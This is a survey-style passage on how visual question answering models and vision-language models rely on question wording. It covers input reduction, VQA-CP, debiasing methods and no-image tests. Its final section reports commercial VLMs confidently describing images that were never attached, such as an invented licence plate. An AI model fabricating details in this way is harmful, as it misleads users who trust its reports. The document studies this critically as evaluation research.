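Instead of looking at the most important words, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the least important ones. They measured a word's importance by how much the probability of the model's answer would fall without it:

importance of word i = f(answer | full question) − f(answer | question without word i)

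In practice, they estimated each word's importance from derivatives, which is faster and, in their tests, picked the same words. Their method, *input reduction*, deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats while the model's answer stays the same. They also tried several orders of deletion to find the shortest possible questions.

They used the same network design as Mudrakarta and colleagues. The method cut the VQA questions to 2.30 words on average. When it cut "What color is the flower?" to "flower?", the network still answered "yellow" and was about as confident as before. The paper gives two sets of probabilities for this example. In one, the probability fell from 0.827 to 0.819, and in the other it rose from 0.847 to 0.918.

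This experiment included people, unlike the truncation test of 2016. Feng and colleagues showed people the images from 200 examples that the network had answered correctly, with either the full question or the shortened one. People scored 76.11% with the full questions and 40.60% with the shortened ones. The questions had been shortened so that the network's answers stayed the same.

The comparison favours the network, because the method searched for words that would preserve the network's answer, not each person's. People still kept more than half of their accuracy with only two or three words, so a photograph and a fragment of a question are often enough for a good guess. But the network was at least as confident in its answers as before, while people could no longer give many of their original answers.

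Feng and colleagues also asked people to choose between the shortened question and one of the same length with words removed at random. For VQA, people preferred the shortened version 61.60% of the time. If each of the 200 examples received one vote, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, which puts 61.60% well above chance. The words left in VQA questions were apparently somewhat more useful than random ones, so the researchers' description of the results across their three tasks as almost fifty-fifty isn't quite true for VQA.

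They attributed the results mainly to overconfidence. Maximum-likelihood training never teaches a network to be unsure when a question makes no sense. To test this, they trained the network further on both ordinary and shortened questions. The new training objective was to maximise:

Σ log f(correct answer | full question) + λ Σ H(shortened question)

H is the entropy of the network's answer probabilities, which is high when the network spreads probability over many answers, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The network's accuracy on full questions barely changed, from 61.61% to 61.54%. When the researchers repeated the reduction, the average length of the shortened questions rose from 2.30 to 2.87 words, and people's accuracy on them rose to 51.85%. The reduction of the flower question now stopped at "What color is flower?" Training on randomly shortened questions did not produce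 this increase in length.

Feng and colleagues also found that deleting one word can sharply change another word's importance score. In a question about a written passage, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after the method had deleted only one other word. A low word score therefore means only that the word has little effect while all the other words are present, and the model might still use it in a slightly different question.

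### Rules that connect words, image patches and answers

Deletion tests give a model questions that nobody would ask. Manjunatha and colleagues avoided this by looking for patterns in the answers that Kazemi and Elqursh's network gave to ordinary questions. The rules they found include the one mentioned earlier that links "why" and "blurry" to "movement".

To include the image in such rules, they cut 300,000 patches out of training photographs and sorted them into 1,250 groups of similar patches. Some groups contained a single kind of object, such as zebras, and others a whole scene, such as people eating. For each validation question, they found the smallest box that contained 30% of the network's attention and matched it to the nearest group. They then stored the question's words, the patch group and the answer in one database entry.

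A rule has the form "if an entry contains these items, it also contains this answer". Its *support* is the share of all entries that contain both the items and the answer. Its *confidence* is the share of entries with those items that also contain the answer. For example, one rule links "how", "many", "burner" and one kind of patch to the answer "4". Its support corresponds to about eight entries and its confidence is 0.38, so about 21 entries contained those items.

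Some of the counting rules suggest that the network used the nouns in the question. When the patch showed a giraffe, the network tended to answer "4" to questions about legs and "100" to questions about spots. If it had used only "how many" and the animal, it would have given the same answer to both. The most common answer to the 33 questions about burners was "4", but questions such as "How many burners are turned on?" sometimes received a different one.

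Other patterns are harder to interpret. For questions about what a man was doing, the answers in the rules included surfing, skateboarding and snowboarding, but for women the researchers found only stereotyped answers such as "texting". They thought this probably reflected the dataset's photographs. The rules can't show whether changing "man" to "woman" in a question would change the answer, because the questions came with different photographs.

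The "blurry" rule contains no patch, which is weak evidence that the network had memorised its answer. Blurry photographs can show almost anything, so each might match a different group, and no group would occur often enough to appear in a rule. The groups also contain mistakes. One that mixed scissors with toothbrushes appears in a rule for the brand "Colgate".

The researchers also examined a question-only model. It answered about 43% of the questions in VQA v2 correctly, but they judged 88% of 200 random answers plausible. For example, when asked what kind of bird was on a branch, it answered "owl" instead of the correct answer, "sparrow". The words of a question may therefore be enough for a model to give a sensible kind of answer, even when that answer is wrong.

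### Removing the question from current models

Researchers have recently repeated the no-question test on VLMs. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) introduced PoVisLE, a set of 2,366 questions in Polish about Polish culture and language, with 1,117 images. In one test, they removed the question but kept the image. The models still received the answer options for multiple-choice questions and an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" for yes/no questions. For open-ended questions, the models received only the image.

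| Model | Multiple choice, full input | Multiple choice, no question | Yes/no, full input | Yes/no, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 65.94% | 55.99% | 83.89% | 51.54% |
| Gemma-4-31B, with reasoning | 64.07% | 51.79% | 80.53% | 51.96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.52% | 47.74% | 78.71% | 50.98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.28% | 53.03% | 80.53% | 45.38% |
| Gemma-4-31B, no reasoning | 56.45% | 39.50% | 76.89% | 53.08% |
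| Qwen3.5-397B, no reasoning | 45.26% | 39.97% | 77.59% | 51.68% |

On multiple-choice questions, the models kept between 70% and 88% of their accuracy when the question was removed. They couldn't have done this by guessing, because Kołos and colleagues rotated the answer options and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it in every rotation. With four options, a random guesser would succeed once in 256 tries (4⁴).

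The likely explanation is that the image and the options together often reveal the answer. If a photograph shows a famous castle and the options are the names of four castles, a person doesn't need the question either. The researchers had also used this test while writing the dataset and reviewed any questions that were too easy for models. Without that step, the models might have kept more of their accuracy.

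A model's score without the question depends heavily on the format of the answers, so these scores don't mean that the models ignore the question when they have it. On yes/no questions, where the options reveal nothing, every model fell to about the level of guessing. All six scored 0% on open-ended questions, but this is uninformative because an image alone doesn't indicate what the question was. The 2017 network did better with empty questions, probably because it had to pick from a list on which "yes" was often right.

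Removing the whole question is also very different from removing half of it. There appears to be no published truncation test of the VLMs of 2025 or 2026, so it remains untested whether they often reach their final answer after only half the question. A VLM can reply that a question seems incomplete, which the models of 2016 couldn't do, so researchers running such a test would have to decide whether to allow that reply or force the model to guess.

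In a related experiment, *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked attention in a VLM from the position where the model produces its answer to the words of the question. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 53.2% when the question came after the image, but didn't change when the question came before it. Other tokens can still pass on the content of the question, so these figures don't measure how much the answer depends on the question overall.

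### Questions about two objects on a table

Simple scenes make it easier to tell whether the wording caused an error. In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) created images of two objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. They made 4,032 images, one for every left-right pairing of 64 objects, and asked about left and right in eight ways. They tested three open models with between 7 and 11 billion parameters: InstructBLIP (BLIP in the table), Llama 3.2 and Idefics2. All three identified the individual objects at least 96% of the time.

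| Task | BLIP | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a statement is true or false | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| Choose a true statement from four | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Choose a false statement from four | 38% | 44% | 43% |
| "Is the A to the left of or to the right of the B?" | 51% | 98% | 85% |
| The same, with "inside of" as an extra option | 31% | 97% | 90% |
| Name both objects in the right order | 36% | 26% | 39% |
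| Name the object on one side of the table | 47% | 88% | 89% |
| Fill in "left" or "right" | 52% | 74% | 84% |

Some of the gaps between rows come from the form of the answer. Naming two objects in the right order, for instance, leaves more room for error than saying "left". Comparisons within a row are more informative, but the researchers grouped variations that reverse the correct answer with those that don't.

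Swapping "to the left of" and "to the right of" in the fourth task's question doesn't change its meaning. When A was on the left, the three models' average accuracy was 89% if "left" came first and 66% if "right" came first. The images were the same, so at least 23% of the answers must have gone from correct to incorrect when the order changed. To check whether the models favoured the first option, Khemlani and colleagues added "inside of" at the beginning or end of the list. This made only about 3 points' difference, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which position was worse, so the reason for the order effect remains uncertain.

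The last task shows the opposite fault. BLIP was 92% accurate at completing "The A is to the ___ of the B" when the answer was "left", but 12% accurate when the objects were reversed and the answer was "right". A model that nearly always answered "left" would produce this pattern, although the 52% average alone looks like random guessing.

All three models did worse than chance on the third task, which asked for a relationship that did not hold. Two of the four statements were always false, so guessing would score 50%. Llama 3.2 scored 44% and Idefics2 scored 43%. Both had usually succeeded at choosing a true statement, so if they had ignored the word "not" completely, they would have scored about 14% and 16%. Their higher scores suggest that they used the word some of the time. When a written description replaced the image, they scored 85% and 86% on the same task. They could therefore process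 the negation, but did so much less reliably when they had to get the positions of the objects from a picture.

These are small models, and the larger VLMs of 2026 may do much better on such scenes.

### Measuring the two faults separately

Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, gave each fault its own score. If M(p) is the model's answer to question p, the two scores are:

- for a rewording with the same meaning: 1 if M(p₁) = M(p₂), otherwise 0
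- for a change that reverses the meaning: 1 if M(p₁) ≠ M(p₂), otherwise 0

The answer to "Which animal has longer fur?" should stay the same when the question is reworded as "Which fur is longer?" and change when it is reversed to "Which animal has shorter fur?" A model that always chooses the animal on the left gets full marks on the rewording and zero on the reversal.

With four options, a random guesser scores 25% on rewordings, where the answer should stay the same, and 75% on reversals, where it should change. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore adjusted any score s above the chance level c to (s − c) ÷ (1 − c). A raw score of 85% becomes 0.8 for rewordings but only 0.4 for reversals. They tested 22 VLMs, including several versions of LLaVA and InternVL2, and found that the models did worst on changes that altered the correct answer, such as negation.

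Neither score depends on whether the answers are correct, so accuracy has to be reported with both. If a model chooses the wrong animal for the original question and the same animal for the reversed one, its second answer is right, but it still fails the reversal test.

Rewording alone can still change many answers. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" On *NaturalBench*, at least one rewording changed the model's answer for somewhat under 40% of the samples.

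That share depends on how many variations researchers try. In a parallel test with 27 small changes to the image, such as shifting it by a few pixels, a single change altered about 7% of the model's answers, but at least one of the changes altered the answer for 36% of the samples. Also, a language model wrote the rewordings, so a few may not have meant exactly the same as the original questions.

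Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers that stayed the same were much more likely to be correct. A changed answer could therefore warn of an error even when the correct answer is unknown. But this check would probably miss errors caused by strong learned associations. A model that has learned to associate rabbits with two ears may answer "2" for the four-eared rabbit however the question is worded.

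Adding words to a question can still make models less accurate. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) added details to questions without changing the correct answers, and the accuracy of three VLMs fell in most cases, though the study did not establish why.

*Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision--Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of putting an instruction to reason before a multiple-choice question, then scoring the option letters immediately, before the model writes any reasoning. In one example, the model gave the correct option, C, a probability of 0.904 without the instruction, but gave option A a probability of 0.980 with it. The model still contained information about the correct answer, so the instruction had mainly affected how the model turned that information into a letter. The test is somewhat artificial,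 because a model told to reason would normally begin with an explanation.

Rewording a question can also remove a clue without changing the correct answer. *SurgCheck* (2026) did this with questions about images of surgery, for example by replacing the name of an instrument with "tool". Accuracy fell substantially, although the images were the same. The two wordings aren't quite equivalent, because the name of an instrument hints at what the surgeon is doing with it. The drop therefore suggests that some of the original correct answers had come from the name rather than from the image.

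## Training models not to answer from the question alone

Removing a clue from a question shows how much a model relied on it. Researchers have also tried to train models that rely less on such clues. To measure progress, they needed a test on which the answers most common in training would be wrong. VQA v2 wasn't enough, because each type of question had much the same common answers in training and testing, so a model could still raise its score by learning them.

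### A test with different common answers

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged both versions of the VQA dataset to create VQA-CP ("CP" stands for "changing priors"). They grouped questions by type, meaning their first few words, and by correct answer. Each group went entirely into training or entirely into testing, and the test set received about a third of the data. A VQA-CP group contains every "What color is the" question with the answer "green", whereas a C-VQA group might contain only those about cones.

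Suppose there are 90 questions of this type:

| Correct answer | Questions | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | Training |
| Blue | 20 | Training |
| Black | 20 | Test |
| Red | 10 | Test |

A model that always answers "white" is right on 67% of questions like those in training and on none of the test questions. A model that recognises the colour in half of the photographs and answers "white" for the rest scores 83% on questions like those in training and 50% on the test. It recognises colours equally well in both cases, so the 33-point difference comes from guessing.

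*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a 2025 survey, illustrates VQA-CP with bananas that are yellow 80% of the time in training and 20% of the time in the test. VQA-CP's actual rule is stricter, because an answer that is correct for a question type in training is never correct for that type in the test. Always giving the most common training answer should therefore score zero, but it scored 8.76% because annotators disagree and their minority answers earn some credit.

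This makes the test severe. In the first version, the correct answer to questions beginning "is there a" is "no" in training and "yes" in the test. A model that learns to answer "no" to all of them is following a rule that had almost no exceptions in its training data, so its failure doesn't prove that it can't use an image.

The table compares ordinary results on VQA v2 with results on VQA-CP v2, the version that most later work uses. Agrawal and colleagues trained each model separately for each test.

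| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only LSTM | 43.01% | 15.95% | 27.1 |
| CNN+LSTM | 51.61% | 19.73% | 31.9 |
| NMN | 51.62% | 27.47% | 24.2 |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% | 27.1 |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% | 23.4 |

These losses are much larger than those on C-VQA. MCB's accuracy fell by 6.8 points on C-VQA and by 26.6 points on the version of VQA-CP built from the same data. Its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, which is worse than random guessing. On "other" questions, which are neither yes/no nor about numbers, it fell from 51.76% to 40.57%.

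The question-only model lost about as much accuracy as the others, so most of these losses probably came from question-based guesses that no longer worked. Between the ordinary test and VQA-CP, CNN+LSTM's lead over the question-only model shrank from 8.6 points to 3.8, but SAN's stayed at 9.0 and MCB's grew from 16.7 to 20.4, so the image helped MCB at least as much on VQA-CP.

Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model, GVQA, that separates recognising what is in the image from choosing an answer. For "What color is the dog?", one part finds the dog and lists what it recognises, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". That part doesn't receive the words "What color is the", so it can't learn which colours are usually the answer to such questions. Another part uses the full question to predict that the answer should be a colour. For yes/no questions, GVQA picks out a word such as "shorts" and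 checks whether the image contains a match.

GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN, the model it was based on. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. On the "other" questions it rose only from 21.74% to 22.14%.

### Training alongside a question-only model

GVQA needed a special design, whereas later methods changed only the training. RUBi, which Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, introduced, adds a question-only branch to an existing model. During training, the branch produces a "mask" with a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and the method multiplies the main model's scores by it:

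masked scores = f(image, question) ⊙ σ(m(question))

Here f gives the main model's raw scores, m is the output of the branch, and σ maps that output to the range from 0 to 1. A softmax then turns the masked scores into probabilities. The researchers train the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. After training, they use the main model without the branch.

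Suppose the question is "What color is the banana?" and the only possible answers are "yellow" and "green". Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so the mask is 0.8 for "yellow" and 0.2 for "green". The photograph shows a green banana, but the main model gives both answers a score of 2. Without the mask, "green" has a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. The mask changes the scores to 1.6 for "yellow" and 0.4 for "green". The probability of "green" falls to 23% and the loss rises to 1.46.

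For a photograph of a yellow banana, the main model might give "yellow" a score of 3 and "green" 1.6, which makes "yellow" 80% likely. The mask raises this to 89% and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.12. The green banana therefore counts for more in training relative to the yellow one. The branch already supplies the guess "yellow", so the main model gains little by learning to make the same guess.

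Over five runs on VQA-CP v2, RUBi raised the average accuracy of the researchers' own model from 38.46% to 47.11%. Accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65% on yes/no questions and from 12.81% to 20.28% on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on the "other" questions. Sampling the training questions so that the answers to each question type were equally common, a much simpler change, gave 42.11% overall. On the ordinary VQA v2 validation set, RUBi lowered accuracy from 63.10% to 61.16%.

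Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, also combined two models during training. They first trained a bias-only model that received nothing but the question type. They then trained the main model as half of a pair and tested it alone. In their simplest version, the *bias product*, the pair's probability for each answer is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities:

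p̂ ∝ p × b

Here p comes from the main model and b from the bias-only model. If the question type and the rest of the evidence are independent once the answer is known, Bayes' rule justifies multiplying p and b, and p needs to represent only the rest of the evidence.

For the green banana, the main model's odds between "yellow" and "green" are 1 to 1. If the bias-only model gives "yellow" 80% and "green" 20%, its odds are 4 to 1 for "yellow". The pair's combined odds are then also 4 to 1, so the pair gives "green" 20% and the loss is 1.61.

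The *learned-mixin* version adds a weight, g, that the main model computes for each example:

p̂ ∝ p × bᵍ

With g = 1, this is the bias product. With g = 0.5, the bias-only odds shrink from 4:1 to 2:1, so "green" gets a probability of 33% and the loss is 1.10. With g = 0, the bias-only model has no effect and the loss is 0.69. In one training example, the model set g to 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer, "no", was correct. It set g to 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" would make no sense.

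The main model can defeat this method by setting g near zero everywhere and learning the usual answers itself. A third version, learned-mixin +H, therefore adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = w × H(softmax(g log b))

H is entropy, as before. When g = 0, all answers are equally likely and the penalty is as large as possible, so the penalty pushes the model towards a larger g. The weight w controls the penalty's strength.

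| Training method | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.18% |
| Bias product | 39.93% |
| Learned-mixin | 48.69% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 52.05% |

The bias product's failure may be due to its independence assumption. In an experiment with artificial clues in a text task, Clark and colleagues found that the bias product could overcorrect. When a clue was useless, the bias-product model gave the answer suggested by the clue an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 34.5% for learned-mixin and the 33% expected from a neutral model. On VQA-CP, though, overcorrecting is an advantage, because the test replaces the usual answers with others.

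### Rewarding attention to the right regions

The other family of methods tries to improve grounding directly. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) used records of which parts of a photograph people needed to see to answer a question about it. Each person started with a blurred photograph and sharpened regions until they could answer the question. These records covered about 6% of the VQA dataset.

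HINT measures how much each region matters to the model by calculating how the correct answer's score would change if the numbers representing that region changed slightly. It then compares every pair of regions. If the model ranks a pair differently from people, the difference between the model's two importance values is added to the loss:

loss = Σ |α′ − α| + λ × usual loss

The sum covers only the wrongly ranked pairs. In each pair, α is the model's importance value for the region that people ranked higher, and α′ is its value for the other region. Suppose people ranked the banana above the fruit stand behind it, but the model gives the banana 0.2 and the stand 0.5. This pair adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to the loss, and adds nothing once the model ranks the banana higher.

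HINT raised the accuracy of the object-based model BUTD from 39.49% to 46.73% on VQA-CP v2. It also raised accuracy slightly on VQA v2, from 62.85% to 63.38%, whereas most other methods had lowered it. The rank correlation between the regions that mattered to the model and those that people used rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still low.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried training the model's attention weights to match the human records, which left accuracy on VQA-CP at 39.37%. They argued that a model can give a region a large attention weight and still ignore its content in later layers. When they hid regions one at a time, the changes in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with the importance values that HINT uses.

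### The same gains from random regions

If HINT works by directing the model to the right regions, directing it to the wrong ones should remove the benefit. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They used HINT and a related method, SCR, which also penalises a model if an important region supports a wrong answer more than the right one. They reversed the human importance values, so that 0.9 became 0.1, or replaced them with random numbers. The table gives average accuracy on VQA-CP v2 over five runs.

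| Regions rewarded in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BUTD) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Those that people found relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant ones | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed at the start | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The choice of regions made almost no difference. Within each method, the relevant-region version and the others also got mostly the same questions right and wrong, with about 90% overlap. Statistical tests found no significant differences between the versions. That alone doesn't prove they were equivalent, but any benefit from the human records must have been tiny compared with the overall gain of 8 or 9 points.

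Shrestha and colleagues attributed the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. With the human records, accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR. Shrestha and colleagues suggested that the models were forgetting the usual answers, which helps when the test has different ones. On VQA v2, where the usual answers still work, validation accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% for both methods. The small gain that Selvaraju and colleagues had reported on VQA v2 came from continuing to train on the whole dataset, not just the examples with human records.

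To check their explanation, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the region-based loss with one that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, including the correct one:

loss = BCE(scores, correct answers) + λ × BCE(scores, 0)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard measure of the distance between scores and targets. The second term contains no information about regions. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data still raised accuracy to 48.9%.

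Weakening a model's learned bias toward the usual answers could still make it depend more on the image. As in the earlier 60–40 example, the same visual evidence can then change the answer, even though the model is no better at finding the right region.

For the same reason, the researchers' criterion that a properly grounded model should improve on both the training and the test data is too strict. A model that stops using a helpful guess can lose accuracy where the guess still works, as happened when Zhang, Goyal and colleagues trained their clip-art model on balanced data.

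The researchers also checked the regions behind correct answers. They counted an answer as properly grounded if the region that most affected it was among the three most relevant ones. Only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's met this standard. Both methods did worse with irrelevant or random regions, so the human records did improve the choice of regions somewhat, but this didn't lead to more correct answers.

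Reich and Schultz (2024) partially defended visual grounding methods in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. These methods assume that the model's input contains the relevant visual information, but image encoders often get it wrong. If an encoder represents a banana as a yellow cup, rewarding the model for using that region can't teach it much about bananas. After correcting this problem in training and testing, Reich and Schultz found that grounding methods could be much more effective. Their result supports the general approach, but it doesn't show that the original gains on VQA-CP came from better grounding.

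### Exploiting the way VQA-CP was built

In the earlier example with 90 questions, a model recognised half of the colours and answered "white" for the rest. If it guessed "black" instead, its test score would rise from 50% to 83% and its score on questions like those in training would fall from 83% to 50%, even though its ability to recognise colours would be unchanged.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, argued that many methods benefited from something like this, whether or not their designers intended it. For each question type, answers common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa. They showed how much methods could benefit by using some that were deliberately useless in practice.

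One method ignores the image and picks an answer at random, with a probability inversely proportional to how common that answer was for the question type in training. Suppose 90% of the training answers for a question type are "no" and 10% are "yes" (some "yes" answers can remain because annotators disagree). The weights are 1 ÷ 0.9 for "no" and 1 ÷ 0.1 for "yes", so the method answers "yes" 90% of the time. If 90% of the test answers are also "yes", it will be right on average for 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

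Another method runs ordinary BUTD but always gives its second-choice answer. A third, the random-image method, trains BUTD on the usual examples and on the same questions paired with unrelated images, where it penalises the model for giving the original answer a high probability. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the table, "familiar data" means 8,000 examples that the researchers held out from the VQA-CP training set, and the other columns are for the VQA-CP v2 test.

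| Method | Familiar data | Test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, inverted | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% |
| BUTD | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% |
| BUTD, second choice | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% |
| BUTD, random images, λ = 5 | 59.28% | 51.15% | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% |
| BUTD, random images, λ = 12 | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% |

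Random guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, including learned-mixin +H, which scored 72.58% on yes/no questions and 31.12% on number questions. Always answering with BUTD's second choice raised its overall test score but cut its accuracy on familiar data by more than half.

Such behaviour was hard to notice because VQA-CP has no official validation set, and many researchers used the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. This can favour a model that reverses the usual answers even if nobody designed it to. Clark and colleagues acknowledged doing this for learned-mixin +H and called it an important caveat. Their other versions didn't need such tuning, so the 48.69% for learned-mixin is more trustworthy than the 52.05% for learned-mixin +H.

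Researchers also usually measured performance on familiar data by retraining their model on VQA v2. This tests a different copy of the model, trained on more balanced answers, so the method has less imbalance to reverse. With λ = 12, the random-image method lost 10.5 points on familiar data from VQA-CP, but only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2.

A defender of these methods could argue that using knowledge about a dataset isn't necessarily cheating. Clark and colleagues explicitly designed their method for biases that researchers already know about. Telling a model that the usual answers may not hold in future is reasonable, but in real use nobody could tell it that they will be reversed. The VQA-CP score also doesn't show whether a model has stopped relying on those answers or is avoiding them.

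Teney and colleagues still considered the benchmark useful. They recommended testing the same trained model on both changed data and familiar data, using the 8,000 held-out examples as the familiar data. They also recommended analysing only the "other" questions, which are much harder to get right by guessing, tuning baselines as carefully as new methods, and averaging small gains over several runs. Shrestha and colleagues wanted researchers to report training accuracy and to build datasets that identify the relevant image region for every question.

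A later benchmark paper, *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022), addressed the missing validation set and the retraining. It also grouped questions by shared keyword, such as "sky", and not only by type. VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's opening words and its answer, so a model could score well on it while relying on a keyword or on an irrelevant object in the image.

### How much a higher score proves

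The scores above imply that about 29% of the VQA-CP v2 test questions are yes/no, 15% are number and 56% are "other". A system that used inverted random guessing for yes/no and number questions and ordinary BUTD for "other" questions would score about 56% overall (0.29 × 83.25 + 0.15 × 49.30 + 0.56 × 43.95), more than any of the methods described here. Yet it would ignore the image for 44% of the questions and be no better than BUTD on the rest.

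By the same arithmetic, yes/no questions account for almost nine tenths of RUBi's 8.65-point gain, and number questions for the rest. The gain shows that the model gave the usual training answers less often. Some of its new answers may have come from the image, but we can't tell from the score how many.

Gains on the "other" questions are better evidence, but they are small. Learned-mixin +H scored 46.97% on them and HINT 45.88%. Ordinary BUTD scored from 42.98% to 47.2%, depending on who trained it, so a gain of 2 or 3 points means little unless the same researchers trained both models with equal care. The random-image method with λ = 5 gained 2.0 points over its own baseline on these questions and lost 2.3 on familiar ones. Teney and colleagues took this as a sign of some real improvement, which is plausible, but a gain of about two points with a similar loss is not decisive.

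Methods that do better on VQA-CP don't necessarily give better answers when the usual answers are still correct for most questions, as their results on GQA-OOD showed.

A more direct measure of grounding barely changed. Cadene and colleagues trained models on the first VQA dataset and compared their attention with the image regions people had used. RUBi changed the rank correlation from 0.431 to 0.443 for their own model and from 0.449 to 0.446 for BUTD, compared with 0.623 between people. Attention weights are a poor guide to what determines an answer, so this doesn't prove that grounding stayed the same. Still, although RUBi raised BUTD's score on VQA-CP v2 by 4.5 points, the attention results don't suggest that the model started using more relevant parts of the image.

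## Withholding the image from vision-language models

Researchers can't retrain most commercial VLMs, but they can ask them visual questions without the images. This *no-image test* resembles a question-only baseline but measures something different. A question-only baseline is trained without images, so its score depends on how well a model that has learned the dataset's patterns can answer from the wording alone. The model in a no-image test was trained with images, and its score depends on everything it learned in training, including general knowledge, and on how it responds when the image is missing.

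Unlike the VQA models of 2016, a VLM can reply that it has received no image, which is the best response but scores zero. A low score can therefore mean that the text doesn't reveal the answers, or that the model didn't guess. A high score doesn't show what the model does when it has the image.

### An early warning from MMStar

In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) gave VLMs the questions from six popular benchmarks without the images. They also tested the language model each VLM was built on. The table shows some results on MMMU, a set of college-level questions where random choice scores 22.1%.

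| VLM | Its language model, no images | VLM, no images | VLM, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 41.2% | 45.1% | 53.6% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 42.9% | 39.4% | 44.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 29.9% | 29.9% | 34.4% |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 25.7% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The images raised Sphinx-X-MoE's score by only 1.2 points. Some questions in the six benchmarks needed no image, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" Others contained their own answer, such as one that asked for the shape of a "round dirt circle".

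Chen and colleagues also suspected that some VLMs had been trained on benchmark questions. They estimated this "leakage" by subtracting the language model's score from the VLM's score without images, which gives 17.9 points for Sphinx-X-MoE. But the language model probably lost some points by refusing to answer or by using the wrong format. With two worked examples in the prompt, it scored 35.1%, which would cut the estimated leakage to 8.5 points. The same change raised the score of another language model, Qwen1.5-72B, from 21.4% to 42.4%.

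To make a benchmark that requires images, the researchers collected 22,401 questions and removed those that more than two of eight language models answered correctly. From the remaining 11,607, human reviewers chose 1,500 that seemed to depend on the image. Random choice scored 24.6% on the resulting benchmark, MMStar, and the best language model scored 26.4%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2%, presumably because it often declined to answer.

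Such refusals can make a model seem to depend more on images than it does. On MMStar, images added 43.6 points to GPT-4V's score and 28.1 points to that of InternLM-XComposer2, an open model. With images, the two models scored nearly the same, 57.1% and 55.4%. Most of the difference between their gains comes from GPT-4V's score without images, which was 13.5%, well below chance.

### Describing images that aren't there

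In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied what VLMs write when an image is missing. They call a response a "mirage" if it describes a nonexistent image without any sign of doubt. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including medicine, art, satellite images and handwriting. Each question refers to an image, but the researchers attached none and didn't mention that it was missing.

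The models, all from 2025, came from three families: GPT-5 (including versions 5.1 and 5.2), Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5). On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked for a licence plate number, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

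GPT-5 served as the judge and counted a response as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. This method may overcount mirages. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave the same instructions to a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, and compared its decisions with those of people. GPT-4o-mini flagged 96% of the mirages that people identified, but people agreed with only 48% of its flags. Their test also included wrong images, which are harder to judge than missing ones, so the overcount on Phantom-0 is probably smaller.

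The prompt also strongly affects how often models produce mirages. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The companies' chat apps detected missing images more often than the same models did through the programming interface, but adding the false statement "Number of attachments: 1" removed this advantage. Software that adds such a line automatically could therefore prevent the model from detecting a failed upload.

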